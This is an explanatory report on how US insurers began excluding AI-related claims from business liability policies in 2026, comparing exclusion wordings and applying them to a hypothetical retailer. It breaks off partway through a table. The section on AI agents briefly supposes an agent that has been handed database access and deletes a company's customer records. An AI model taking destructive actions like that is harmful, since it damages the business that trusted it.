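# How businesses responded to AI liability exclusions in their 2026 policy renewals

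## How business insurance came to exclude AI

Liability insurance protects a business against the cost of harming other people. When a customer, client, employee or investor sues, the insurer pays for lawyers and any damages. Until recently most such policies in the United States did not mention artificial intelligence, and businesses could generally assume that insurers would treat a claim involving AI like any other. In January 2026 insurers gained standard wording for excluding AI-related claims from ordinary policies, and state regulators approved most requests to use such wording. Businesses faced these exclusions, or the prospect of them, at renewal, when an insurer replaces an expiring policy and may change its terms. They could negotiate the wording, buy separate AI cover, shift the risk to their software suppliers or bear it themselves.

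### What a liability policy pays for

In return for a premium, an insurer agrees to defend the policyholder, the business that buys the policy, against any claim the policy covers, usually by hiring and paying lawyers. It also agrees to pay a settlement or judgment up to a stated limit. The defence is valuable even against a weak claim, because a lawsuit that fails after two years still results in two years of legal fees. An exclusion is a term that removes a class of claims from cover, and it normally means the insurer doesn't have to defend those claims or pay them.

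Insurers divide liability among several policies, and a mid-sized company may hold all of those below.

| Policy | What it covers | An AI-related claim of that kind |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial general liability (CGL) | Injury to other people, damage to their property, and certain advertising harms such as defamation | A customer follows a chatbot's faulty instructions and gets hurt |
| Errors and omissions (E&O) | Claims that a professional or technology service was done badly | A consultant passes on AI-drafted advice with a costly mistake in it |
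| Directors and officers (D&O) | Claims about how managers ran the company or what it told investors | Shareholders sue over exaggerated statements about an AI product |
| Employment practices liability (EPLI) | Claims by workers and applicants, such as discrimination | A rejected applicant blames biased screening software |
| Cyber | Data breaches and network failures, including the policyholder's own costs | An AI tool exposes customers' records |

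The standard AI exclusions began in the CGL policy. Its Coverage A is for bodily injury and property damage, and its Coverage B is for "personal and advertising injury". *The AI Coverage Gap*, a guide by the law firm Lathrop GPM, says Coverage B traditionally includes defamation, invasion of privacy and the misappropriation of advertising ideas. Insurers also treat harm from a finished product or a completed job as a separate category, called products and completed operations.

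The divisions between policies are less clear than the table suggests. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), another law firm's commentary, notes that a company accused of overstating its AI capabilities may look to both its D&O and its cyber policy, and that a dispute over biometric data could fall under cyber, technology E&O or CGL cover. There are also gaps in cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from a Washington policy institute, reproduces a chart that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of corporate policy. It lists cover as available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for 9 and excluded for 90. CSIS treats the chart as showing that insurers are in retreat, which is probably too strong. The chart dates from October 2025, before insurers could use the standard exclusions, and many of the 90 exclusions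 must reflect the ordinary division of labour between policies. D&O policies, for example, were never meant to cover bodily injury. But the chart does show how few policies cover any one kind of claim. Bodily injury from an AI defect falls under CGL and product liability cover, and a business that loses those has little other insurance for it.

Policies also differ in which year's contract applies to a claim. CGL policies are usually occurrence policies, which means the policy in force when the injury happened applies, however late the lawsuit. E&O, D&O, EPLI and cyber policies are usually claims-made, which means the policy in force when someone makes the claim applies. For example, a business's policies might all renew on 1 July 2026 with a new AI exclusion, and an AI error in March might lead to a lawsuit in September. If the error injured a customer, the old CGL policy applies, without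 the exclusion. If it cost a client money, the new E&O policy applies, and its exclusion can bar coverage for work the business did before the exclusion existed. The business may still be covered if it told its insurer about the problem before July, as many claims-made policies allow.

Most business policies last a year. During that year an insurer generally cannot cut cover without the policyholder's agreement, but a renewal is a new contract, and the insurer may offer it at a different price or on different terms. Insurers usually change the terms through an endorsement, a page added to the policy. The law firm Fenwick warned businesses that their 2026 renewals might also narrow cover through a revised definition or a question on the application form, with no conspicuous "AI exclusion" anywhere in the document.

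### Silent AI cover

A policy that never mentions AI may still pay for losses that AI causes. Coverage lawyers call this silent AI cover. A commercial general liability (CGL) policy covers bodily injury in general terms and then lists exceptions. If no exception names AI, an injury caused by an AI-guided machine is treated like any other injury. Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?* that traditional policies absorbed AI-related losses "because nothing in those policies said otherwise".

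It is unclear whether insurers ever meant to provide this cover. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025), an analysis of the new standard exclusions, explains that the existing general liability forms were not written with generative AI in mind and that the exclusions would clarify this intent. It also says that adding an exclusion will generally reduce cover, because nothing had specifically excluded the risk before. These explanations conflict, because a business cannot lose cover it never had. The second fits the older policies better, and CSIS reports general agreement that policies written before the AI boom do cover AI risks. A business could still face a dispute over a particular claim. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported a warning in September that policy wording that doesn't mention AI could leave claims open to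 argument under cyber and E&O policies, among others.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company wrote a report in July 2026 with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CSIS, the report estimated that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents, software that takes actions on its own, was in silent cover that nobody had priced. The company sells AI insurance and benefits if the figure alarms insurers and their customers, so the estimate is best treated as a rough indication.

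Insurers had faced this problem before. About twenty years ago, Lyons recalls, they found that standard policies were covering hacking and data-breach losses they had never priced. They responded to this "silent cyber" cover by adding exclusions and selling separate cyber policies. The first cyber policies, which were narrow and had low limits, appeared in the late 1990s. According to CSIS, they became mainstream only after the breaches at Target, Sony Pictures, Anthem and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers losses to learn from.

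The AI exclusions have come faster than the cyber exclusions did, and perhaps before businesses could readily replace the lost cover. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that when the standard CGL policy dropped cyber risks, businesses could already insure them under a separate policy. In 2026, the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI policy for building contractors from an admitted insurer, which is licensed by a state and must submit its policy wording to the regulator. Specialist AI policies existed, but mostly for other kinds of customers.

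### Why insurers want AI out

An insurer sets a premium by estimating how often claims will arrive and what each will cost. Insurers have decades of records on warehouse fires but only scattered cases involving AI, and the losses in those cases vary too widely to give a useful average. CSIS lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars over an Air Canada chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

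The total number of US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, though from a small base, according to data from Testudo, a firm that sells AI liability insurance. Most of the litigation is not about the harms at the centre of a CGL policy. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Alana McMullin, a Lathrop GPM partner who works on insurance disputes, says it has centred on intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and securities. That helps to explain how John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, could speak in October 2026 of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The thin record makes AI hard to price, but it is not evidence that AI has been expensive for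 general liability insurers.

Insurers also know little about what their customers do with AI. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the London market, surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and concluded, in a passage that CSIS quotes, that "insurers are remote to insureds' use of AI" and collect little data on it when they assess a customer. Economists have long pointed out that an insurer that cannot tell careful customers from reckless ones must charge both the same price, which attracts the reckless, deters the careful and leaves the insurer with the worse customers. Once insured, a business also has less reason to watch its systems closely. Excluding AI removes both problems. Asking better questions would partly solve them too, and some insurers have begun to do so. CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley, a specialist insurer, now require answers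 about AI governance as a condition of cover.

The most serious reason is that one AI failure may affect many policyholders at once. An insurer with 10,000 policyholders, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of a $100,000 claim, should expect about ten claims a year, or $1 million. If the claims are independent, there will seldom be more than 20 in a year, and a premium somewhat above $100 per policyholder will be enough. But if all 10,000 rely on one AI model, with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of failing for everyone at once, the insurer will have no claims in almost every year and 10,000 claims, costing $1 billion, in about one year in a thousand. The long-run average is still ten claims a year, but spreading risk over many customers, which is how insurance works, no longer helps.

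Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon described the same fear in remarks to the *Financial Times* quoted by CSIS, saying that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". In the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, a single fault in ordinary software caused many losses at once. One fault can also cause many losses within a single business. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line that passes an entire defective run before anyone notices, which leads to thousands of identical claims instead of one bad unit.

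This is a good argument for limiting an insurer's exposure to a shared model, but a weaker one for excluding every claim in which AI played some part. A single contractor's botched AI estimate is no more likely to be repeated across the country than one done by hand. Marsh's executives made a related objection in October 2026. Nick Studer, who runs the firm's risk business, said that much AI risk develops from existing risks and that it would be "impossible to unbundle it from the causal pathways" to a loss, so exclusions would produce disputes and gaps. Marsh makes money by arranging cover for businesses, so it has a commercial interest in keeping that cover broad.

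Verisk, the data company whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) wrote the standard exclusions, argues that they keep insurance available. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write them, told Insurance Journal that an insurer must be willing to accept an exposure for the premium it collects, and that without exclusions underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". By this reasoning, a roofing company that uses an AI design tool is better off with a policy that covers ladder accidents but excludes the tool than with no policy.

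The argument holds for any insurer that would have refused the roofer. How many would have refused is unknown, but during the years of silent cover insurers kept selling CGL policies while their customers took up AI, which is some evidence that they would not have. Insurers also have commercial reasons to cover AI. McMullin expects some to avoid broad exclusions because these would make their policies less attractive, and others to accept AI risks for an extra premium. Verisk and the trade press call the exclusions "optional", but the insurer, not the customer, decides whether to apply them.

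### From a draft to a customer's policy

Someone drafts the wording of an AI exclusion, an insurer (or ISO on insurers' behalf) files it with a state regulator, and the regulator approves or accepts it. A customer loses cover only when the insurer then attaches the exclusion to that customer's policy. Accounts of the exclusions often treat these four events as one.

ISO's drafts are unusually influential because so many insurers build on its forms, which are the basis for roughly 82 per cent of US property and casualty policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insurers had asked for a way to deal with generative AI, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. In July 2025, ISO published six forms, which insurers could use from January 2026. The three that apply to general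 liability became the best known. CG 40 47 excludes claims arising from generative AI, which produces text, images or code, from both main parts of the CGL policy. CG 40 48 excludes them from Coverage B alone, and CG 35 08 excludes them from separate cover for products and completed operations.

Verisk's *2025 Year in Review* describes a collection of draft forms, some of which the company has no plans to file. But Verisk expected to file generative AI exclusions for its businessowners policy, a package for smaller firms, in the second half of 2026. CSIS reports that by July, ISO was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

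In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, as The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* summarised. Berkley had written its own exclusion, broader than ISO's, for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that claims would probably increase. It also said that it had no current plans to use its exclusion, but it wanted the option, which a filing provides. By April 2026 Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway had also filed to adopt either the ISO forms or their own equivalents, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026).

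These filings were part of a large seasonal volume of insurance forms. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 forms that insurers filed between 1 January and 21 April, including 13,000 in January. Exclusions made up 38 per cent, twice the share of forms extending cover. The count includes endorsements on every subject, so it does not show how many exclusions concerned AI, though presenters of the data called generative AI a "very big topic".

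Approval means different things in different states. For rate filings, NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, distinguishes states that require prior approval from "file-and-use" states. Many states make a similar distinction for policy wording. In a file-and-use state, an insurer may start using a document it has filed without waiting for a decision, although the regulator can object later. In its published list of ISO's own filings, the Texas Department of Insurance labels the relevant column "Date approved /accepted".

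On 23 April 2026 the technology news outlet The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI-related damages. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland had approved the most, according to PYMNTS. The figure does not measure the share of businesses affected. One insurance group may own a dozen companies, each of which files in dozens of states, so a small number of groups could account for the 80 per cent. Approval also does not mean that regulators officially found the exclusions to be good policy. State regulators oversee solvency and consumer protection, as CSIS points out, and do not generally tell insurers which risks to take on.

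Exclusions had begun to take effect in January, so a business that renewed in the first weeks of the year could have received one about three months before the report made the approval rate public. Some businesses may have received one even earlier. Independent Agent notes that certain surplus lines insurers, which take on risks that the ordinary market declines, were already using AI exclusions before the ISO forms became available. States largely exempt these insurers from filing their wording, so they can add an exclusion to a policy without a regulator reviewing it.

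Almost nobody had good information about the last step, attachment. In July 2026 Lam did not know how many insurers were adopting the forms he had helped to write, and McMullin thought this might stay unclear until renewals came in. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells a policy meant to replace the excluded cover, had predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would use the forms immediately. That does not seem to have happened, as Rosanes was still reporting in September that most insurers' wording did not mention AI.

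### What the filing counts measure

The fullest published count comes from Trades Coverage, which reviewed state filings up to 31 July 2026. It found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions, up from none a year earlier. They covered the District of Columbia and every state but Minnesota, and 2,369 of them (about 58 per cent) were already in force. Nearly all the records, 3,955, concerned kinds of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly hold, including commercial general liability, umbrella, and errors and omissions policies. Monthly filings peaked at 413 in February.

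A record in force means that an insurer may use the exclusion in that state. The insurer might attach the form to every policy it sells there, to a few customers whose use of AI worries it, or to none, as AIG said of its own plans. An insurer that files in 40 states can produce 40 records before it changes any policy. In September, Rosanes's article on the ISO exclusion cited the 2,369 records correctly in its text, but its headline put the exclusion on "thousands of CGL policies". The headline may well be right, but the number of records doesn't show how many policies carry the exclusion.

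The count may understate insurers' intentions to exclude AI. An insurer can authorise ISO to file standard forms on its behalf, and a search for insurers' own filings may then miss that insurer. The data also leave out the surplus lines market, where Rosanes expects exclusions to be more widespread than the filings suggest. Trades Coverage is a licensed seller of insurance to contractors and stands to gain if they worry about gaps in their policies. State filings are largely public, so others can check its arithmetic, but its choice of what to count and its emphasis on the small contractor who used AI for one estimate deserve some caution.

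According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. This is consistent with the previous figure, because 60 insurers filing once in each of 50 jurisdictions would already produce 3,000 records. These insurers are a small fraction of those operating in the United States, but they include several of the largest, and a business insured by one of the largest was far more likely to find an AI exclusion in its renewal papers than the count alone would indicate.

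## What the AI exclusions say and which claims they reach

The cover a business loses to an AI exclusion depends on its insurer's wording, and the wordings in use in 2026 differ widely. ISO's exclusions add a sentence or two and a definition to the policy. Its *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, fits on one page. W.R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion has four numbered clauses and nine examples, and it can bar claims against a company that has never used AI.

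An AI exclusion has three elements. The definition determines which technology counts as AI. The lead-in phrase, such as "arising out of", sets how closely the claim must be linked to that technology. The remaining words name the conduct or harm that the insurer will not pay for. The exclusion's reach depends on all three. A very loose lead-in phrase excludes fewer claims if the exclusion applies only to the policyholder's own use of AI, and a short list of harms can still remove all coverage for AI-related claims if those are the only harms the policy covered.

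### The main wordings compared

PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces ISO's three general liability forms in full. They share a definition and a lead-in phrase, and differ only in the cover they remove. CG 35 08 amends a separate products and completed operations policy, which some businesses buy instead of the products cover inside an ordinary CGL policy. A business whose CGL policy includes products cover would get CG 40 47 instead.

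Berkley wrote its exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies (fiduciary policies protect the people who run employee benefit plans). *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, a National Law Review article by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, prints the full text. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, a post on the law firm Pillsbury's Policyholder Pulse blog, quotes part of a different wording that Hamilton Insurance Group has used. Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (2026), an alert from a law firm that advises policyholders, quotes a fuller clause with the same lead-in phrase. The alert doesn't name the insurer, but the clause is probably Hamilton's or a close variant of it.

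| Wording | Policy it changes | What counts as AI | Lead-in phrase | Conduct or harm excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | CGL, Coverages A and B | Generative AI: trained systems able to create "content or responses" | "arising out of" | Bodily injury, property damage, personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | CGL, Coverage B only | Same | Same | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Separate products and completed operations cover | Same | Same | Bodily injury and property damage |
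| Berkley, absolute | D&O, E&O, fiduciary | Almost any AI, including systems that only predict or recommend | "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" | Anyone's use of AI; the policyholder's statements about AI; breaches of AI law; demands to investigate AI risks |
| Hamilton type | Policies that cover "wrongful acts", probably E&O or similar | Generative AI: systems that produce text, images, audio or synthetic data from prompts | "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" | Use of generative AI; in the Haynes Boone clause, only use "by the insured" |

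Neither the ISO forms nor Berkley's contain a carve-back, an exception that restores cover for named claims.

### Which technology counts

ISO's definition of generative AI covers systems that learn from data and can create content or responses. According to Independent Agent, Verisk drew it from government sources and NAIC definitions. The same article distinguishes generative AI from other AI, which processes data and makes decisions. By that distinction, software that forecasts demand or flags suspicious card payments falls outside the ISO exclusions.

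The boundary is less clear than this suggests, because the forms don't define "responses" and an insurer could argue that a risk score is a response to the data someone entered. The definition also depends on what a system can do, regardless of how it was used. If a shop asks a large language model only to rate delivery routes from one to ten, the model still meets the definition because it could have written text about the routes.

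Berkley's definition avoids the problem by including nearly everything. It follows, almost word for word, the definition of an AI system that the OECD, an intergovernmental body, wrote to describe the whole field. It covers any machine system that infers from its input how to produce "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Policyholder Pulse points out that, read literally, this includes kinds of machine assistance that companies had used for years before generative AI. Spam filters and route planners would probably qualify.

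The Hunton lawyers argue in National Law Review that brokers, risk managers, claims staff and judges will read the definition differently because they do not understand what happens inside an AI system. This is only partly convincing, since anyone can see that a hiring tool makes recommendations without knowing how it works internally. The objection is stronger for older software that follows fixed rules, where it may take an expert to say whether the program "infers" anything.

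Hamilton's definition gives ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney and DALL-E as examples. Google renamed Bard in 2024, so the list is already dated, but this does no legal harm because the list is not exhaustive. The definition's reference to prompts may matter more, because a generative system that runs in the background, without a user typing anything, fits the definition less clearly.

Some other insurers drafted less carefully. The Insurer (2025), a trade news service, examined a Cincinnati Financial filing whose definition of AI starts with any technology that lets machines mimic human thinking or learning, then borrows the OECD's words, and ends with a phrase about synthetic content that appears to limit the whole definition to generative AI. Frederick Mutual's definition was circular, because it used artificial intelligence to define artificial intelligence. Insuraviews, a firm that analyses insurance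 filings, found that regulators had rejected less than 1 per cent of the generative AI exclusions outright. Independent Agent lists over-broad language and missing or inadequate definitions among the regulators' reasons.

### How close the link must be, and to whose AI

"Arising out of" and "attributable to" both require a causal connection between the AI and the harm, although many courts accept a loose one for "arising out of". "In any way involving" doesn't require a cause. For example, if an accountant gives bad tax advice from memory and then uses ChatGPT to tidy the grammar of the letter, the client's loss does not arise out of AI in ordinary English, but the claim arguably involves it. Haynes Boone considers "in any way involving" the main danger in the clause, since it is easy to imagine generative AI playing some part in the events behind a claim.

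The exclusions also differ in whose use of AI they apply to. ISO's lead-in phrase refers to the technology without specifying who used it. Lathrop GPM warns that the exclusion may apply whether a business built the tool or obtained it from someone else, and Insuraviews found that the 2026 filings generally don't distinguish between the two. Read literally, the ISO wording could even exclude a claim by a customer who was hurt by following their own chatbot's advice on assembling a product. Berkley's wording explicitly applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity". The clause that Haynes Boone quotes has the loosest lead-in phrase of the group, but it applies only to use by the insured.

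### "Actual or alleged" use

Berkley's exclusion and the Haynes Boone clause both apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers usually decide whether to defend a lawsuit by reading the complaint, before anyone has established the facts. If a customer sues over an "AI pricing system" that turns out to be a spreadsheet, the insurer can cite the word "alleged" to support its refusal to pay for a defence. The word "actual" applies when the complaint never mentions AI but the evidence later shows that a business relied on it.

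CSIS calls the phrase extraordinarily broad because a plaintiff need only assert that AI was involved for the insurer to invoke the exclusion. CSIS is right about that, but the insurer must still show that the claim satisfies the lead-in phrase. One passing reference to AI in a long complaint about bad management does not obviously make the claim "based upon" the use of AI. The Hunton lawyers nevertheless expect some insurers to refuse any claim that mentions AI.

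A plaintiff's lawyer who knows about the exclusion may prefer to plead ordinary negligence and not mention AI, because a defendant without insurance may be unable to pay. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* calls the dependence of coverage on the plaintiff's framing "classification risk". The same failure can be described as a software fault, a privacy breach or an employment dispute, and each description falls under a different policy.

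ISO's AI exclusions don't use the words "actual" or "alleged". The texts in PropertyCasualty360 show that in the same batch of forms, ISO excluded "actual, alleged or threatened" assault and "actual or alleged" human trafficking. A policyholder can therefore argue that ISO knew how to exclude mere allegations and chose not to for AI. This argument may not help much at the start of a lawsuit, when the insurer is looking at the allegations anyway, but it should help more at the end, if the AI allegation has proved false and the remaining question is who pays the settlement.

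### Five claims against an invented retailer

Tansley Home is a hypothetical, publicly traded retailer that sells furniture online and in 40 shops. It holds CGL, E&O, D&O, EPLI and cyber policies. Five claimants sue it over events in which AI played a part.

An exclusion harms Tansley only if its wording applies to the claim and the policy containing it would otherwise have paid. In the table below, "lost" means the exclusion removes cover Tansley had, "kept" means the cover survives, and "none to lose" means the policy would not normally have paid for such a claim even without the exclusion.

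| Claim | Policy that would normally pay | CG 40 47 | CG 40 48 | Berkley | Hamilton type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's wrong safety advice injures a customer | CGL, Coverage A | Lost | Kept | None to lose | None to lose |
| An AI-written advertisement copies a rival's slogan | CGL, Coverage B | Lost | Lost | Usually none to lose | Usually none to lose |
| A rejected applicant blames a vendor's screening tool | EPLI | None to lose | None to lose | Lost, if the EPLI policy carries it | Arguable, if the EPLI policy carries it |
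| A shopper slips where AI drafted the cleaning rota | CGL, Coverage A | Arguable | Kept | None to lose | None to lose |
| Shareholders sue over statements about AI | D&O | None to lose | None to lose | Lost | Arguable, if the D&O policy carries it |

A customer asks the chatbot on Tansley's website whether a tall bookcase needs fixing to the wall. The chatbot says no, and the bookcase falls and breaks her wrist. Bodily injury is central to what a CGL policy covers, but CG 40 47 removes the cover on almost any reading because the AI's answer is itself the mistake. Tansley's best reply would be that the bookcase was unstable and had no warning label, which would be faults with or without a chatbot.

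CG 35 08 would have the same effect if Tansley had bought its products cover separately, because standard policies treat instructions about a product as part of the product. It would not affect the other four claims. Berkley's exclusion names chatbots, but D&O and E&O policies usually exclude bodily injury, so Tansley's would not have covered this claim anyway. If the chatbot had misstated the refund policy, as Air Canada's did, the customer's loss would have been only financial, and Berkley's wording could have removed E&O cover for it.

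A marketing assistant publishes a headline written by an AI tool, and it turns out to be a competitor's slogan. Standard Coverage B covers infringing another company's slogan in an advertisement, but both CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 exclude this when the text came from generative AI. CG 40 48 is milder for a business that mainly worries about injuring people. Because advertising agencies rarely injure anyone, it may be nearly as bad for them as the full exclusion, CG 40 47.

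Tansley may have had less cover than it thought even before the AI exclusion. The standard CGL policy excludes trademark infringement, and a rival that had registered its slogan would probably sue on that ground too. Some E&O policies cover advertising and publishing, and if Tansley had bought one of those, a Berkley or Hamilton exclusion in it would matter too.

Suppose a retailer uses a vendor's software to score job applications, and an applicant claims that it marks down older people. The claim resembles *Mobley v. Workday*, a class action in federal court in California against a company that supplies hiring software. Such claims fall under employment practices liability insurance (EPLI) rather than the commercial general liability (CGL) policy, so a retailer worried about its hiring software has no reason to contest the AI exclusion CG 40 47.

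Berkley's definition covers the scoring tool because a score is a prediction or a recommendation. It also refers to "any person or entity," so Tansley could not avoid the exclusion by arguing that the vendor used the AI. Berkley designed the exclusion for other policies, but Fenwick and Lathrop GPM report that absolute exclusions have appeared in employment practices policies.

A definition of generative AI such as Hamilton's probably does not include a tool that produces only numbers. But if the vendor later rebuilt the tool on a large language model that writes a paragraph about each candidate before scoring them, the tool would meet the definition. Tansley could then lose cover partway through a policy year because of a software update it didn't know about.

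A store manager asks an AI tool to draft the weekly cleaning rota. One afternoon, a shopper slips on a wet floor. In one version, the tool left a gap in the rota that afternoon and the manager didn't notice. In another, the rota was fine, but the cleaner was late back from lunch.

An insurer could plausibly argue under CG 40 47 that the first injury arose out of generative AI, although a manager working without AI might have left the same gap. In the second version, the AI's only connection to the wet floor is that it wrote a document the cleaner ignored, and "arising out of" should not extend that far. If an insurer put "in any way involving" into a CGL policy instead, it could try to refuse both claims.

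Advisers to policyholders take the risk of a broad reading seriously. Lathrop GPM thinks that even incidental use of an AI tool may trigger the ISO exclusions. *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, says that AI tools now support building-site activities such as scheduling and safety, and that CG 40 47 may leave gaps in coverage for them. Rosanes describes a white paper by the law firm Reed Smith and Haven Safety AI, which sells investigation software. It raises a similar problem in workplace safety, where a company uses AI to investigate accidents and the AI's output contributes to a worker's injury. All of these firms advise or sell to businesses that the exclusions could affect, and none cites an insurer that has refused such a claim. In July 2026 McMullin told Insurance Journal that there had not yet been a leading court case on how to read the exclusions.

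The ambiguity matters more to Tansley than the clear loss of cover for the chatbot, because claims against shops for slips and falls are much more common than claims for injuries from chatbots. The shopper will probably know nothing about the rota, so the complaint will describe a wet floor. The insurer may begin defending the case and find out about the AI months later, when a manager explains how the shop plans its cleaning. Saini reported that John Doyle of the broker Marsh warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", which seems most likely in a claim like this.

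Tansley told investors that AI forecasting would cut its unsold inventory by a third. Inventory did not fall, and shareholders sued after the share price dropped. A fall in the share price is neither an injury nor property damage, so a CGL policy would never have paid for it, with or without the ISO forms.

Berkley's second clause excludes claims based on a company's statements about AI, including claims that it exaggerated a real system or made one up. The clause also applies to a company's assessment of threats from competitors' AI, so a retailer with no AI of its own could lose D&O cover if shareholders sued it for telling investors that an automated rival posed no threat. The lawyers writing in National Law Review thought insurers would probably use the exclusion first against shareholder lawsuits of this type. McMullin likewise expected the first court disputes over AI exclusions to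 concern D&O and E&O policies.

The Hamilton type is harder to apply, because demand forecasting may not be generative AI. And if the shareholders' complaint is that Tansley never used the technology it boasted about, there may be no use of AI to exclude. The insurer would reply that the lawsuit still "involves" the use that Tansley claimed, and either side could win that argument.

### Smaller limits and narrower definitions

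An insurer can cut cover for AI without excluding it, for example by setting a sublimit, a lower ceiling on payments for one kind of claim. CSIS reports that some cyber and E&O policies still nominally cover AI-related losses, but only up to a small fraction of the policy's full limit. Suppose Tansley has a $5 million E&O policy with a $250,000 sublimit for AI. If the policy counts legal fees against the limit, as many E&O policies do, a lawsuit that costs $400,000 to defend would use up the AI cover before Tansley paid the claimant anything.

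Insurers can also redefine what the policy covers, as Fenwick warned. For instance, an E&O policy that covers "professional services" might define these, at renewal, as services that employees perform, which would leave out work that software does by itself. The change is easy to miss. It also shifts the burden of proof in a dispute, because the insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, while the policyholder has to prove that the claim fell within the cover.

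Fenwick adds that even an endorsement promising AI cover can reduce cover if it lists a few covered situations and an insurer treats the list as complete.

AI exclusions can also appear in umbrella and excess policies, which businesses seldom read. These policies pay once a claim has used up the limit of the policy beneath, and Independent Agent reports that insurers filed about 40 per cent of generative AI exclusions for them. Suppose Tansley had a $1 million CGL policy with no AI exclusion and a $10 million umbrella policy with one. If a court awarded the customer $3 million for the bookcase injury, the CGL policy would pay $1 million and Tansley would have to pay the other $2 million, even though it had appeared to be fully insured.

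### AI agents

ISO's three general liability forms do not mention AI agents, and Verisk does not appear to have published a separate exclusion for them by early December 2026. Joe Lam of Verisk discussed the company's AI exclusions in July with Insurance Journal, whose article does not mention one for agents. But Insuraviews found that definitions in insurers' 2026 filings increasingly named autonomous agents alongside language models and image generators. Independent Agent compares an AI agent to a digital employee with broad access to a company's systems, and predicts litigation over what distinguishes an agent from a chatbot.

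It is unclear how much more cover a separate agent exclusion would remove from a CGL policy, because most current agents run on large language models, which can create text and code and so already meet ISO's definition of generative AI. A new form might prevent policyholders from arguing that an injury arose from an agent's action and not from any content or response, for example if an agent unlocks a warehouse door and a visitor falls down a lift shaft. It could also extend to agents that use no generative model.

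Many of the losses that agents are likely to cause, such as deleted records and mistaken payments, fall outside CGL policies, so the wording of cyber and E&O policies matters more for these losses. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, warned that conventional policies were not designed for agents and that disputes might already be forming. Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, reported in August that agents were raising new questions for cyber insurers, which had spent years defining what counts as a hack. Cyber policies commonly cover losses from unauthorised access. If Tansley gives an agent the password to its customer database and the agent deletes the records, nobody has broken in, so Tansley's cover may depend on whether the policy also includes accidental damage by a system Tansley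 trusted.

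## The April 2026 legal advice and its first step, an audit of AI use

A business cannot tell what an AI exclusion will cost it until it knows where it uses AI. In April 2026 several US law firms published advice for policyholders on the new exclusions, and two of them told businesses to audit their AI use before their next renewal. Most of the advice concerned later steps, such as negotiating the wording or fighting a refusal to pay. The audit got a sentence or a short paragraph, although the later steps depend on it.

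### What the firms advised

The broadest advice came from Jones Day, which had published its note by 10 April. It advised risk managers and in-house lawyers to learn how their companies use AI, including whether the use is incidental or a core function. They should then check renewal offers for exclusions, negotiate any they find, consider AI-specific cover and resist broad denials. The firm's July 2024 paper, *Anticipating Artificial Insurer Defenses*, matched AI claims to existing policies and advised businesses to review their insurance, but did not suggest that they examine their own use of AI. Businesses had less need to do so under silent AI cover, because insurers had no AI exclusion to invoke.

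The law firm Lowenstein Sandler gave similar advice in an article for Bloomberg Law, telling businesses to "map your AI footprint" before applying for cover. United Policyholders, a non-profit that helps insurance customers, reposted the article on 15 April. Haynes Boone and Pillsbury both published advice on 13 April. Haynes Boone concentrated on negotiation and did not mention an audit. Pillsbury, on its Policyholder Pulse blog, told businesses to be careful about what they say about AI in insurance applications, but mostly covered arguments to use after an insurer denies cover.

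On 28 April, Buchalter's *AI Insurance Coverage* (2026) advised businesses to review their policies before they introduce AI, because using AI might limit or "even void" their cover. Buchalter doesn't explain how using AI could void a policy, but it would most likely be through a wrong answer on the application form.

None of these five firms advised businesses on their contracts with AI vendors, but others did in the same weeks. EPIC (2026), an insurance broker, warned about "as is" clauses in its April guide to AI vendor contracts. On 1 May, DLA Piper lawyers Birrane, Thupari and Fulton (2026) listed indemnity for AI claims among the terms a contract should address in *Insuring AI*. The law firm Honigman covered the subject at length in *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, published in May.

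| Firm | Examine own AI use | Negotiate the exclusion | Consider AI-specific cover | Contest a denial | Vendor contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
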